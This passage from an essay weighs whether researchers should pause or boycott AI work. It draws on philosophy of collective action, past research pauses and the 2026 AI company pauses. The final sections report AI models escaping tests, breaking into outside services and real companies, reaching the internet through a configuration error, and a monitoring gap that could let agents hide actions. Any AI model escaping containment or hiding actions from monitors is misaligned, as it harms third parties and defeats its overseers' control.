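| Expected effect through tipping | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| **Total expected effect** | **0.11** | **1,100** |

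On these numbers, the academic's pause does 10,000 times as much good as the user's. In both columns, about nine-tenths of the total comes from the chance of tipping the decision. If nobody could replace the academic, his total would rise only from 1,100 to 1,500. His total would be 10,100 if his chance of tipping the decision were 1 in 100, and 110 if it were 1 in 100,000. Replaceability matters more than tipping only when that chance is below 1 in 10,000.

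The usual objection therefore addresses the smaller part of the pause's total effect. A stronger argument that the academic's pause is pointless would be that OpenAI is nowhere near changing its policy.

The formula is easy to misapply. The direct effect is negative if the academic was looking for dangerous behaviour and his replacement is less careful. The effect of the collective decision is also negative if the group is wrong about what should happen. A researcher who stops without telling anyone has almost no chance of tipping a company's decision, because the company can't respond to a protest it doesn't notice. The formula also leaves out what a researcher loses by stopping. For the user, even a small loss to her research could outweigh 0.11 units.

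### Whether a tiny chance counts

The probability of tipping a decision is the hardest input to estimate, and philosophers disagree about how to do it. Much of their debate goes back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which examined cases where many people together do great harm or good even though no single act seems to matter. Kagan (2011) describes his paper *Do I Make a Difference?* as a long-delayed reaction to that book.

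Kagan's best-known example is a shopper who wonders whether to buy a chicken from a factory farm. Suppose the shop orders another 100 chickens after every 100 sales. Most purchases won't trigger an order, but a shopper who doesn't know how many chickens the shop has sold has a 1 in 100 chance of triggering an order for 100. The expected effect of buying one chicken is therefore one more chicken ordered. In *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell reduces the argument to 1/N × N.

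Suppose OpenAI would change its policy if 50 of its consultants left. A consultant who has no idea how many others are leaving might give herself a 1 in 50 chance of being the fiftieth, so her expected effect is a fiftieth of the benefit of the change. Kagan would let her claim that fiftieth only if she had a real chance of being decisive. He wouldn't credit her merely for having been in the group, because a person's share of a result has no particular connection with the difference she made.

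Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that people usually know enough to see that their chance of making a difference is much lower than 1/N. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gets rid of the rest. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. By Kagan's reasoning, a customer would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 extra shirts, for an expected effect of one extra shirt. But anyone who knows Richard's sales record can see that he has almost no chance of selling exactly 18,001, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero. The expected effect depends mostly on how far the likely total is from the threshold, and real supply chains have buffers that absorb a single purchase.

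For a subscriber, OpenAI is probably a lot like Richard. A company with that many customers has to plan around forecasts, and one cancellation is too small to stand out from normal variation. There is also some evidence about the company's threshold, since OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts in October even though nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the Fields medallists' complaint by late September. Endorsing a complaint is a much weaker step than withdrawing work, and the company did respond in other ways, but the number theorist has no reason to think that one more cancellation would have changed its policy.

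Buffers matter for the academic with early access too, so being in a small group doesn't guarantee him influence. Suppose OpenAI has 20 outside testers and needs 15. The company can easily spare him if everyone else stays, but his departure leaves it short if five others have already left. He would learn more from asking the other testers about their plans than from any general argument about small contributions.

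Chappell replies to Budolfson in *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable?* (2020). He thinks the best arguments for an individual not to bother are equally arguments for the whole group not to bother. If it would take an enormous number of people to get through the buffer, for instance, the effort may not be worth it for them collectively either, in which case there is no conflict between what each person should do and what the group should do.

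This works for some boycotts but doesn't cover a common situation. Fifteen testers might easily be able to change the company's policy by leaving together, a sacrifice all of them would accept, but each correctly expects the others to stay, so leaving alone would be a waste. The testers need a way to learn one another's intentions, and conditional pledges are an attempt to provide one.

Sometimes there may be no threshold at all. In another post, *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Chappell discusses the philosopher Julia Nefsky's distinction between an extremely small chance of making a difference, as in voting, and a chance of making only a very small difference. The number theorist's chats, if OpenAI trains on them, fall into the second category. They might make the next model imperceptibly better, but no particular chat would take it from harmless to harmful.

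Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, discusses Parfit's example of such a case. Ten thousand men are suffering from thirst in a desert, and 10,000 people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart that will supply the men. Each pint gives each man about one extra drop, which he won't notice. Yet if everyone keeps their pint for that reason, the men go on suffering.

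Some philosophers say that a person should add her pint of water in order to take part in a good joint project. Nefsky doesn't think this is enough. If the pint is useless, it is hard to see how adding it counts as doing one's part. If a donor only has to express concern, she could do so by holding up a banner and keep the water. Nefsky instead argues that an act can help bring about a result, and make real progress towards it, without deciding whether the result happens.

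She also limits which groups can give a person reasons. If everyone in a city walked down the same quiet street at once, people would be crushed, but that is no reason for one person to avoid the street on an ordinary day. Similarly, even if a boycott would work if every mathematician joined, the number theorist has little reason to join when there is no prospect that enough of them will. And if she mainly wants to show solidarity with AHM, she can sign a statement without giving up ChatGPT.

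Kagan, Budolfson and Nefsky would probably all take the early-access academic's pause seriously, as long as other testers might join him. They differ more over the subscriber. Under Kagan's method, her pause could be credited with a small but fair share of the total effect, while under Budolfson's it would be credited with almost none. I think Budolfson is more convincing here, because 1/N is a sensible estimate only if she knows nothing about how close the threshold is.

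### When the most optimistic researcher decides

All of this assumes that the group is right and that the researcher only has to decide whether joining is worth it, but either of them may be wrong. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use the term "unilateralist's curse" for a problem that arises even when everyone means well. If any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, the most optimistic of them decides for the rest.

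Suppose 15 laboratories have each found the same way to make models much better at hacking, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each laboratory judges such questions correctly three times out of four, and they make their mistakes independently. If each acts on its own judgement, the chance that all 15 keep quiet is 0.75 to the power of 15, or about 1 per cent. The method therefore gets out about 99 per cent of the time, although most of the laboratories are usually right. If they vote and follow the majority, they publish only when at least eight are wrong, which happens about 2 per cent of the time.

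Even a small group can face a substantial risk. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, if each person wrongly favours a mildly harmful project about one time in six, the chance that at least one of four people goes ahead with it is about a half.

A careful researcher can reduce the problem without a vote by considering when her decision matters. It changes the outcome only if the 14 others who looked at the same question all held back, which suggests that she has missed something. The post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* calculates what happens if everybody reasons this way. With 15 people who are each right three times in four, someone who favours publishing should do so only about 15 per cent of the time. By the same formulas, the chance of a harmful publication falls from 99 per cent to about 43 per cent. That is still far worse than voting, and few people would choose their actions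 at random.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend talking first, then deferring to a law, an institution or a majority vote if disagreement remains. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused recombinant DNA research until they could agree on its safety. A researcher who defers to the group can still argue publicly that its decision is a mistake.

This reasoning supports a pause when one actor is enough to cause the harm and nobody can easily undo it. A university group that tests hacking models with an internet connection meets both conditions, since one escape could damage other people's systems however careful other groups are. The group has a good reason to follow the October letter's advice to disconnect by default, even if it trusts its own precautions. The argument may also apply to the companies that AGMAI addressed. If one laboratory solves a whole field's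 open problems and publishes the solutions, its rivals can't undo this by holding off.

The unilateralist's curse applies much less to work that other people will check. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, describes a researcher whose software finds a promising malaria drug but flags possible side effects. She should pass it on, because the later stages of drug development exist to catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small risks of extreme harm, badly regulated areas and new technologies, and he expected future AI to fit all three descriptions. The number theorist's lemma is more like the malaria drug, since referees will read it before anyone relies on it.

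### Why one requester may not be enough

The same mathematics applies in reverse when any one person can block something, so the most pessimistic person decides. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the god Baldr can leave the underworld only if everything weeps for him, but one giantess refuses and he has to stay.

Researchers who stop whenever any group asks them to would create this situation for themselves. If 15 advocacy groups each judge projects correctly three times out of four, and one objection is enough to stop a project, a worthwhile project has only about a 1 per cent chance of going ahead. The number theorist should therefore treat AHM's appeal as one judgement among several. The medallists, AGMAI and the Leiden Declaration all considered similar problems, and none asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

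She also shouldn't count each signature as a separate judgement. A commenter under the post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that if 90 per cent of people take their opinion from the same guru, their agreement is worth about as much as the guru's opinion. A thousand mathematicians who signed because they trust Terence Tao have added weight to his view, but less than if each had checked it independently.

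The post itself objects more broadly that deferring to the majority would have stopped some very valuable dissent. Its examples include Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, and Galileo, whom an earlier draft of Bostrom and colleagues' paper also mentioned. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether their principle would have done more good than harm in the past. But they reply that people may remember successful rebels better than reckless ones, and that other pressures have often already made people too obedient.

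The unilateralist's curse is also hard to apply to mathematics because Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone wants the same thing and disagrees only about whether a project will achieve it. AHM and OpenAI disagree partly about what mathematics is for, and averaging their opinions can't settle that. The result would also depend on who gets a vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that there is a case for including everyone affected as well as those able to act. A vote among the AI laboratories on whether to keep solving open problems could easily have the opposite result from a vote among mathematicians.

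### Promising to stop if enough others do

A conditional pledge is a promise to stop that takes effect only when a stated number of others have made it. It is meant for people who would stop together but see no point in stopping alone. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted online in May 2026, sketches such a pledge for employees of frontier laboratories. Its author asked for comments and could not lead the project.

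Each employee would promise to stop working on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees of each frontier laboratory signed. The author leaves both numbers open and would first survey employees about what they could accept. The provisional list of laboratories is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Employees could take unpaid leave, strike against company policy, or come to work but do only safety research.

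Signing the pledge has little downside before the threshold is reached, as long as the names stay secret. Once it is reached, many researchers stop work together, so a laboratory can't simply hand one person's work to a colleague. In the invented example, if a mass departure cut the academic's replaceability from 0.8 to 0.3, his direct effect would rise from 100 units to 350. The group would also have a much better chance of changing the company's decision than he had alone.

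The threshold is difficult to set, because if it is too low, the signatories risk their jobs for a stoppage that the companies can absorb, and if it is too high, the stoppage never begins. Requiring N people from *each* laboratory also lets the staff of any one laboratory block the whole plan, which is the giantess problem again. The author asks whether a version without the Chinese laboratories would be worthwhile. Only about 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's staff signed "Pacing the Frontier", which did not ask them to stop any work, so a pledge that puts jobs at risk would probably need a modest N.

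It is hard to verify signatories while keeping their identities secret. Signatories would give their real names and prove where they work, but until the condition was met, the organisers would publish only a count for each laboratory, labelled "Org. A" and so on. These counts would let people see the threshold approaching and prepare. The author admits to having no real solution for confirming where someone works without the employer finding out, and thinks every way of checking a work email address carries some risk. A leak could be especially serious for foreign employees in the United States, because someone on an H-1B visa who loses a job has 60 days to find a new sponsor.

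Some people may also break their promise once the pledge takes effect. Each signatory would gain from the slowdown even if she quietly kept working, and she might get ahead of her absent colleagues. Publishing the names would make this embarrassing, but the proposal includes no way to check that someone who comes to the office is doing only safety research. Signatories should be able to withdraw before the pledge takes effect, for example if they change jobs, so the count could fall just as others are relying on it.

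How serious the temptation is depends on what people want. Axios describes the laboratories' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on whatever the other does, so a promise without enforcement is weak. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between two states over superintelligence and finds other possibilities. If both states fear losing control of AI enough, each may prefer to pause as long as the other does too, and the obstacle is a lack of trust. A conditional pledge suits that situation well. If the fear is greater still, each state prefers to pause even while the other races. The preprint concerns states, and its results depend on assumptions such as a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe from racing, so it can't show which of these situations laboratory employees are in.

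One commenter doubted that a walkout would matter much if progress depends more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author replied that laboratories still need their researchers, but that a walkout may not be able to have a major effect for much longer. Axios' report that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's internal code by June 2026 supports the second point. As AI does more of the work, human employees become easier to replace, and a pledge that would have worked in 2026 may be useless a few years later.

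### The boycott of Elsevier

Many researchers have joined public pledges before, although not conditional ones. In 2012, the mathematician Timothy Gowers, now a member of AGMAI, criticised the publisher Elsevier on his blog for its high prices and for selling journals in bundles full of unwanted titles. His post led to the petition "The Cost of Knowledge", where researchers could promise not to publish in Elsevier's journals, referee for them or do editorial work. Nearly 16,000 researchers signed over about four years, and more than 80 per cent of them promised not to publish in the journals.

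Heyman, Moors and Storms (2016), in *On the Cost of Knowledge*, checked whether signatories had kept this promise. They searched Google Scholar, personal websites and similar sources for later papers by about 500 signatories in chemistry and 500 in psychology who had pledged not to publish with Elsevier. They couldn't identify 21 per cent of the sample, and another 19 per cent seemed to have published nothing since signing. After signing, 23 per cent had published with Elsevier and 37 per cent had published only elsewhere, so 38 per cent of those found to have published had broken the pledge.

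That figure may make the signatories look less committed than they were. Many of those who broke the pledge were neither first nor last author and may have had little say in where the paper went. Others may not have realised that Elsevier owned the journal they published in, such as *Cell*. But the figure could also be too generous, because Heyman and colleagues gave people the benefit of the doubt when dates were missing and couldn't count papers that Elsevier had rejected. They also didn't compare signatories with similar researchers who hadn't signed, so some of the 37 per cent may have kept their promise without changing their behaviour. The study doesn't cover mathematicians, who started the protest and may have been more committed.

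The boycott had some effect. Early on, Elsevier withdrew its support for the Research Works Act, a US bill that would have restricted open access to research. The editors of its journal *Lingua* later resigned together and founded a new open-access journal. Heyman and colleagues still thought further change was unlikely without help from universities or funders. They estimated that about 5,000 researchers in all fields were clearly keeping the pledge, a tiny share of the world's scientists. An author who joined the boycott gave up a possible boost to her career, while Elsevier could publish someone else's paper instead.

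Universities had more bargaining power. In 2015 the Dutch universities, negotiating with Elsevier as a group, asked academics to resign as editors of its journals. An LSE blog post (2015) reported that the universities might later ask scientists to stop publishing there too. They soon agreed with Elsevier to gradually make articles by Dutch scientists open access, though critics thought the deal was poor. An institution can be hard to replace even when each of its members is easy to replace. But its pressure may still not be enough to transform a large company. When scientists at the University of California later launched a boycott, Khoo, in *Boycotting Elsevier Is Not Enough*, expected the publisher to survive that as well.

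### The boycott of KAIST

A much smaller boycott drew a response within hours. In February 2018, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) opened a centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. According to Fortune (2018), local news reported that the centre would develop software for AI-based missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of that year.

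On 4 April, 56 AI and robotics researchers from 30 countries announced that they would no longer visit KAIST, host its staff or join its research projects. *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reproduces their letter, in which they said the boycott would last until KAIST's president gave assurances that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

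According to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban*, KAIST replied that it had no plans to develop such weapons. The boycott continued for a few days because its organiser, Toby Walsh, thought the president's statement left some questions unanswered (Crowder, 2018). On 9 April the researchers accepted the president's assurances and ended the boycott. New Atlas (2018) reported that Walsh was very pleased and applauded the institute for doing the right thing.

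It is less clear that the boycott changed anything inside the centre. When a journalist asked about the letter before its release, KAIST denied any plan to build autonomous weapons, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off*. If the denial was true, the boycott produced a public commitment but did not stop any research. The centre stayed open, the commitment still allowed AI weapons under human control, and the accounts of the settlement mention no inspections.

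Even so, the 56 people who signed the KAIST letter got what they asked for, while the nearly 16,000 who protested against Elsevier got only part of what they wanted. The KAIST signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, whom a university can't easily replace as collaborators. They asked for one specific promise, which KAIST could easily give if it was telling the truth. Refusing a few visits was also a much smaller sacrifice for them than avoiding a major publisher for years would have been for a young chemist.

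OpenAI's early-access testers and public supporters are more like the KAIST signatories, and its ordinary subscribers are more like Elsevier's authors. But OpenAI would give up much more by promising to stop testing open problems on internal models than KAIST did by making its promise. The testers might be more likely to succeed if they pressed for one of AGMAI's smaller requests, such as a count of the problems the model failed to solve.

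## What earlier research pauses achieved

The Elsevier and KAIST campaigns were boycotts, whereas AGMAI asked companies to stop a kind of research. Most precedents for such a request come from biology. Biologists have paused work on gene splicing, bird flu and mirror-image cells, sometimes on their own initiative and once because the US government withheld funding. AI laboratories ignored a request to pause in 2023, but two of them stopped parts of their work in 2026.

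A pause can succeed in two ways: researchers may actually stop, and they may use the time to find a safer way of working. In some of these pauses, researchers stopped but did not find a safer way to work.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack and several other biologists feared that the altered bacteria might escape and infect laboratory workers, and they pleaded with him to hold off. Berg left out the last step, putting the DNA into the bacteria. This is the closest historical case to the number theorist's, because colleagues with no power over a researcher asked him to stop. They objected to a single step, for a reason he could judge himself.

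Berg then chaired a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues, including James Watson, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Most of molecular biology could carry on, but they wanted researchers to wait on these experiments until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to contain them. They also proposed an international meeting to work on both.

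Nobody inspected laboratories during the pause, but participants later said that everyone had complied. This is plausible because few groups had mastered the methods and their members knew one another. Academics would also have had little to gain from a secret experiment they couldn't publish.

The meeting, held in February 1975 at Asilomar in California, ended the pause after seven months. About 140 people attended, mostly biologists, with some lawyers and physicians. They agreed to match the precautions to the risk, on a scale from minimal to high. For riskier experiments, researchers would need restricted-access laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned the recommendations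 into rules for its grant holders. It relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

This pause succeeded in both ways. But researchers were less careful about the rules once they were competing for a valuable product. Nicholas Wade reported in *Science* in 1977 that a San Francisco team racing to clone the gene for rat insulin had used a plasmid (a ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria) before the NIH had certified it. The team destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid.

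Critics mostly object that the organisers kept the meeting to laboratory safety and set aside biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argue that scientists thereby decided for everyone which risks counted, and left the public to react to technologies that experts had already approved. One such reaction came in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents looked into them.

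The criticism is fair, but the pause could end because the question was narrow. About 140 people could agree in four days on which kind of laboratory each type of bacteria needed, but they probably would not have agreed on the proper purposes of genetic engineering even by now. It would be just as hard for a meeting to agree on AHM's vision of a science that centres human understanding.

### Bird flu

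By 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. More than half of the people known to have caught H5N1 had died. A US advisory board wanted the teams to leave key details out of their papers, and some scientists thought the experiments should never have taken place.

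On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause. They would not make H5N1 viruses that might spread more easily among mammals, or experiment with the ones they had already made. But they would keep testing strains that appeared in nature, because people needed to know whether those were becoming more dangerous.

The signatories came from most of the leading groups, and the work requires high-security laboratories that funders and national authorities already supervise. A researcher who broke the pause would therefore have been fairly easy to spot, although the signatories set up no system to check for this.

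The researchers planned to pause for 60 days so that governments and the World Health Organization could discuss the experiments and set conditions for them, but this took much longer. They ended the pause after a year, on 23 January 2013, and only for countries that had settled their conditions. Scientists in the United States, or with US funding, were still to wait until the US government published its rules, which it did the next month.

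The pause gave governments time to write some rules, but it did not keep the method secret. The advisory board changed its mind in March 2012, and both teams published in full while the pause was still running. The pause also did not settle whether such experiments were worth the risk. The people who wanted to resume the work had decided when to do so. In August 2013, Fouchier, Kawaoka and others announced plans for similar experiments with H7N9, another bird flu, and a year later the government took over the decision.

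### The US funding pause

In October 2014, after several accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories, the White House and the US health department stopped new funding for some "gain-of-function" research. The halt covered experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. Officials also asked everyone already doing such work, with or without federal money, to pause voluntarily while the government reassessed the risks and benefits.

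The NIH could enforce the funding half of the pause because it was paying for the research. The pause eventually affected 21 projects (early counts gave 18), and the NIH exempted ten of them. That it exempted nearly half suggests the original definition was too broad. Officials had defined the research by its possible results, so the pause covered work such as adapting the MERS virus to mice, which scientists needed for testing treatments. AGMAI leaves "advanced" undefined, which could cause similar problems.

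Much less is known about the voluntary half. The government didn't ask privately funded researchers to report whether they had stopped, so there is no way to tell how many did, or how many there were. This makes it a poor precedent for regulators who hope a voluntary request will be enough for researchers they don't fund.

The pause lasted three years and two months, until December 2017, when the health department began requiring a panel to weigh the risks and benefits of such projects before anyone funded them. In 2019 *Science* reported that the panel had approved new flu experiments by Kawaoka and Fouchier. Two public health experts, Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, complained that the government had kept the panel's reasoning secret. The dispute was still unresolved in May 2025, when President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for a broader class of "dangerous" gain-of-function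 research until officials had written another policy.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, which are mirror images of each other, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but stopped when she and others concluded that such an organism might evade immune systems and resist existing antibiotics.

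In December 2024 she and 37 other scientists, including the Nobel laureates Greg Winter and Jack Szostak, argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. They also asked funders not to pay for attempts. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

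Complying is easy for now because nobody knows how to make a mirror cell. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" estimated that it would take at least a decade and a large, costly effort, which funders could hardly overlook. Benjamin List, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, questioned the urgency for the same reason. But this may be the best time to ask, because hardly anyone has a career, product or company that depends on making one.

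Adamala's colleagues have found it harder to agree on which research to rule out. Ting Zhu, whose group in China makes mirror-image enzymes, has defended research on mirror molecules, while others worry about a mirror ribosome, which would let a cell build its own mirror proteins. Adamala stayed in synthetic biology, where the same difficulty arises. In July 2026 her laboratory announced "SpudCells", artificial cells that can feed, grow and reproduce. Scientists still described them as only near-living, so a mirror version is presumably some way off. But researchers who learn to build an ordinary cell from scratch also learn part of how to build a mirror one.

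The pause had no end date and was still in effect in 2026. Lifting it requires strong evidence of safety, which may never come. Adamala and her colleagues accept this because they think the world can do without mirror bacteria, but few people who ask for a pause in AI want it to be permanent.

### The 2023 letter on AI

On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter called "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

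No leading laboratory agreed to pause. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, but he gave no sign that the letter was the reason. He also complained that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Google confirmed in May that it was training a new model, Gemini, and in December it claimed that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most tests. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July, less than four months after signing the letter.

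Some of the researchers the letter cited also criticized it. Its first reference was a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four replied that the letter focused on imagined future minds and neglected harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power. They wanted rules that would force companies to disclose their training data and take responsibility for their products. A six-month halt to larger models would not have addressed any of those harms.

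Their objection resembles the later criticism of Asilomar, that the people who called for the pause had chosen the wrong question. The letter also had practical weaknesses. "More powerful than GPT-4" is hard to apply in advance because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until they have trained it. A limit on the computing used in training would have been easier to measure. The signatories listed work for the laboratories to do during the six months, mainly on shared safety protocols, but scheduled no meeting to agree on them. Most signatories also had no large training run of their own to give up.

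The letter did make it respectable to discuss a pause, and governments held their first summit on AI safety that November. They might well have held it anyway after the success of ChatGPT.

### The company pauses of 2026

The companies' own pauses followed accidents. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face and, as Fortune (2026) reported, four other services that the company didn't name. OpenAI immediately stopped some of the work in its research clusters, including runs in which frontier models could execute code. In August, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training by trial and error) for its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs and tests continued.

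OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it would first validate its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the models would behave as intended. OpenAI later reported in *Path to Astra* that it had restarted the run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold. It may have had good reasons, but only the company could judge whether it had enough "more evidence" to meet its own condition.

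Anthropic disclosed its own measures at the end of August, after finding that its models had broken into real companies during tests. By its account in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, researchers who normally handle the first stage of training worked on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work. Criteria that a team can fail to meet are a better condition than a promise to gather evidence, even if Anthropic itself judges whether the team has met them.

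Both companies used the time to change how they work. A further report by Fortune (2026) describes an OpenAI system that alerts safety staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and pauses the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and built a tool that blocks apparent escape attempts.

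These measures did not prevent the next incident. On 20 September one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training and much of its other work with its most capable models. It then set teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from their restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

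On 29 September, when AGMAI asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems, OpenAI was nine days into this pause. It had therefore probably already stopped, for an unrelated reason, much of the testing that the group objected to. It started again two days after the request. An outsider who noticed that testing had stopped could easily have thought the mathematicians' request was the cause.

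Outsiders also learned that the pause was over only on 23 October, when OpenAI announced that it had resumed training three weeks earlier (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The day before, the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

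On 30 November, Anthropic announced a longer delay, postponing pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave better protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and better alignment as the main reasons. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve its successors.

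Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questions whether anyone outside Anthropic could confirm the delay, since nobody else saw the original date or will see the new one. It accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus is better evidence than a blog post, but it doesn't show whether the security work will be finished in January.

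Others think the delay is real but much too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls for many years of slower development, which he thinks would require an agreement with China because the US lead is far shorter than that. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants to slow down instead. So even the company that has gone furthest doesn't present its delay as a first step towards a general halt.

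### What the successful pauses had in common

| Pause | Planned end | How long it lasted | Who decided that it was over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | When scientists understood or could contain the hazards | 7 months | The Asilomar meeting |
| Bird flu, 2012 | 60 days | 1 year; longer with US money | The researchers, subject to national rules |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | When the government had a policy | 3 years 2 months | US health department and NIH |
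| Mirror life, 2024 | Strong evidence of safety | Still in force | Nobody yet |
| AI training, 2023 | At least 6 months | Never began | Not applicable |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | 2 weeks; largest run until safeguards and evidence sufficed | 2 weeks; largest run restarted 28 August | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | When safeguards were stronger | 11 days | OpenAI |
| Anthropic pretraining, November 2026 | January, or later | At least 6 weeks | Anthropic |

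The gene-splicing and bird flu researchers stopped, as far as anyone can tell, and so did Adamala. In each case some of the requesters gave up their own experiments, which made it hard for colleagues to dismiss them as outsiders or rivals. The requesters also asked for a small part of a field to stop, in terms that a specialist could apply in the lab. Such requests can succeed without being legally binding.

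Making a pause useful took more than stopping work. Berg and his colleagues had planned a meeting that could answer a technical question, and the NIH was ready to make the answer a condition of its grants. The flu researchers had only a deadline, which they missed by ten months because they were waiting for governments to make decisions. A researcher who receives a request to pause could fairly ask what will be done during the pause and who will do it, neither of which AHM's appeal specifies.

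Biologists also had the advantage of having no customers to lose by pausing, though they did risk losing time and credit for being first. The gene-splicing pause came before there was a biotechnology industry, and nobody yet sells anything that depends on a mirror cell.

### How far AI differs

The number of people involved is not the main obstacle to a pause. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, perhaps fewer than the laboratories that could splice genes in 1974. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier development at roughly tens of thousands. That is far too many to meet at Asilomar, but governments could still identify them.

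But these companies are rivals, and some are in countries that distrust each other. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Competition between American companies also discourages pausing. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training if its models advanced faster than its ability to make them safe, partly because an executive saw no sense in binding only one company while competitors were "blazing ahead".

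Much more money is at stake as well. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November. Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and OpenAI also says its September pause hurt its competitive position. Investors may be less worried than executives. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced its delay, but this is weak evidence that investors approved, because index funds had to buy the stock that day for other reasons.

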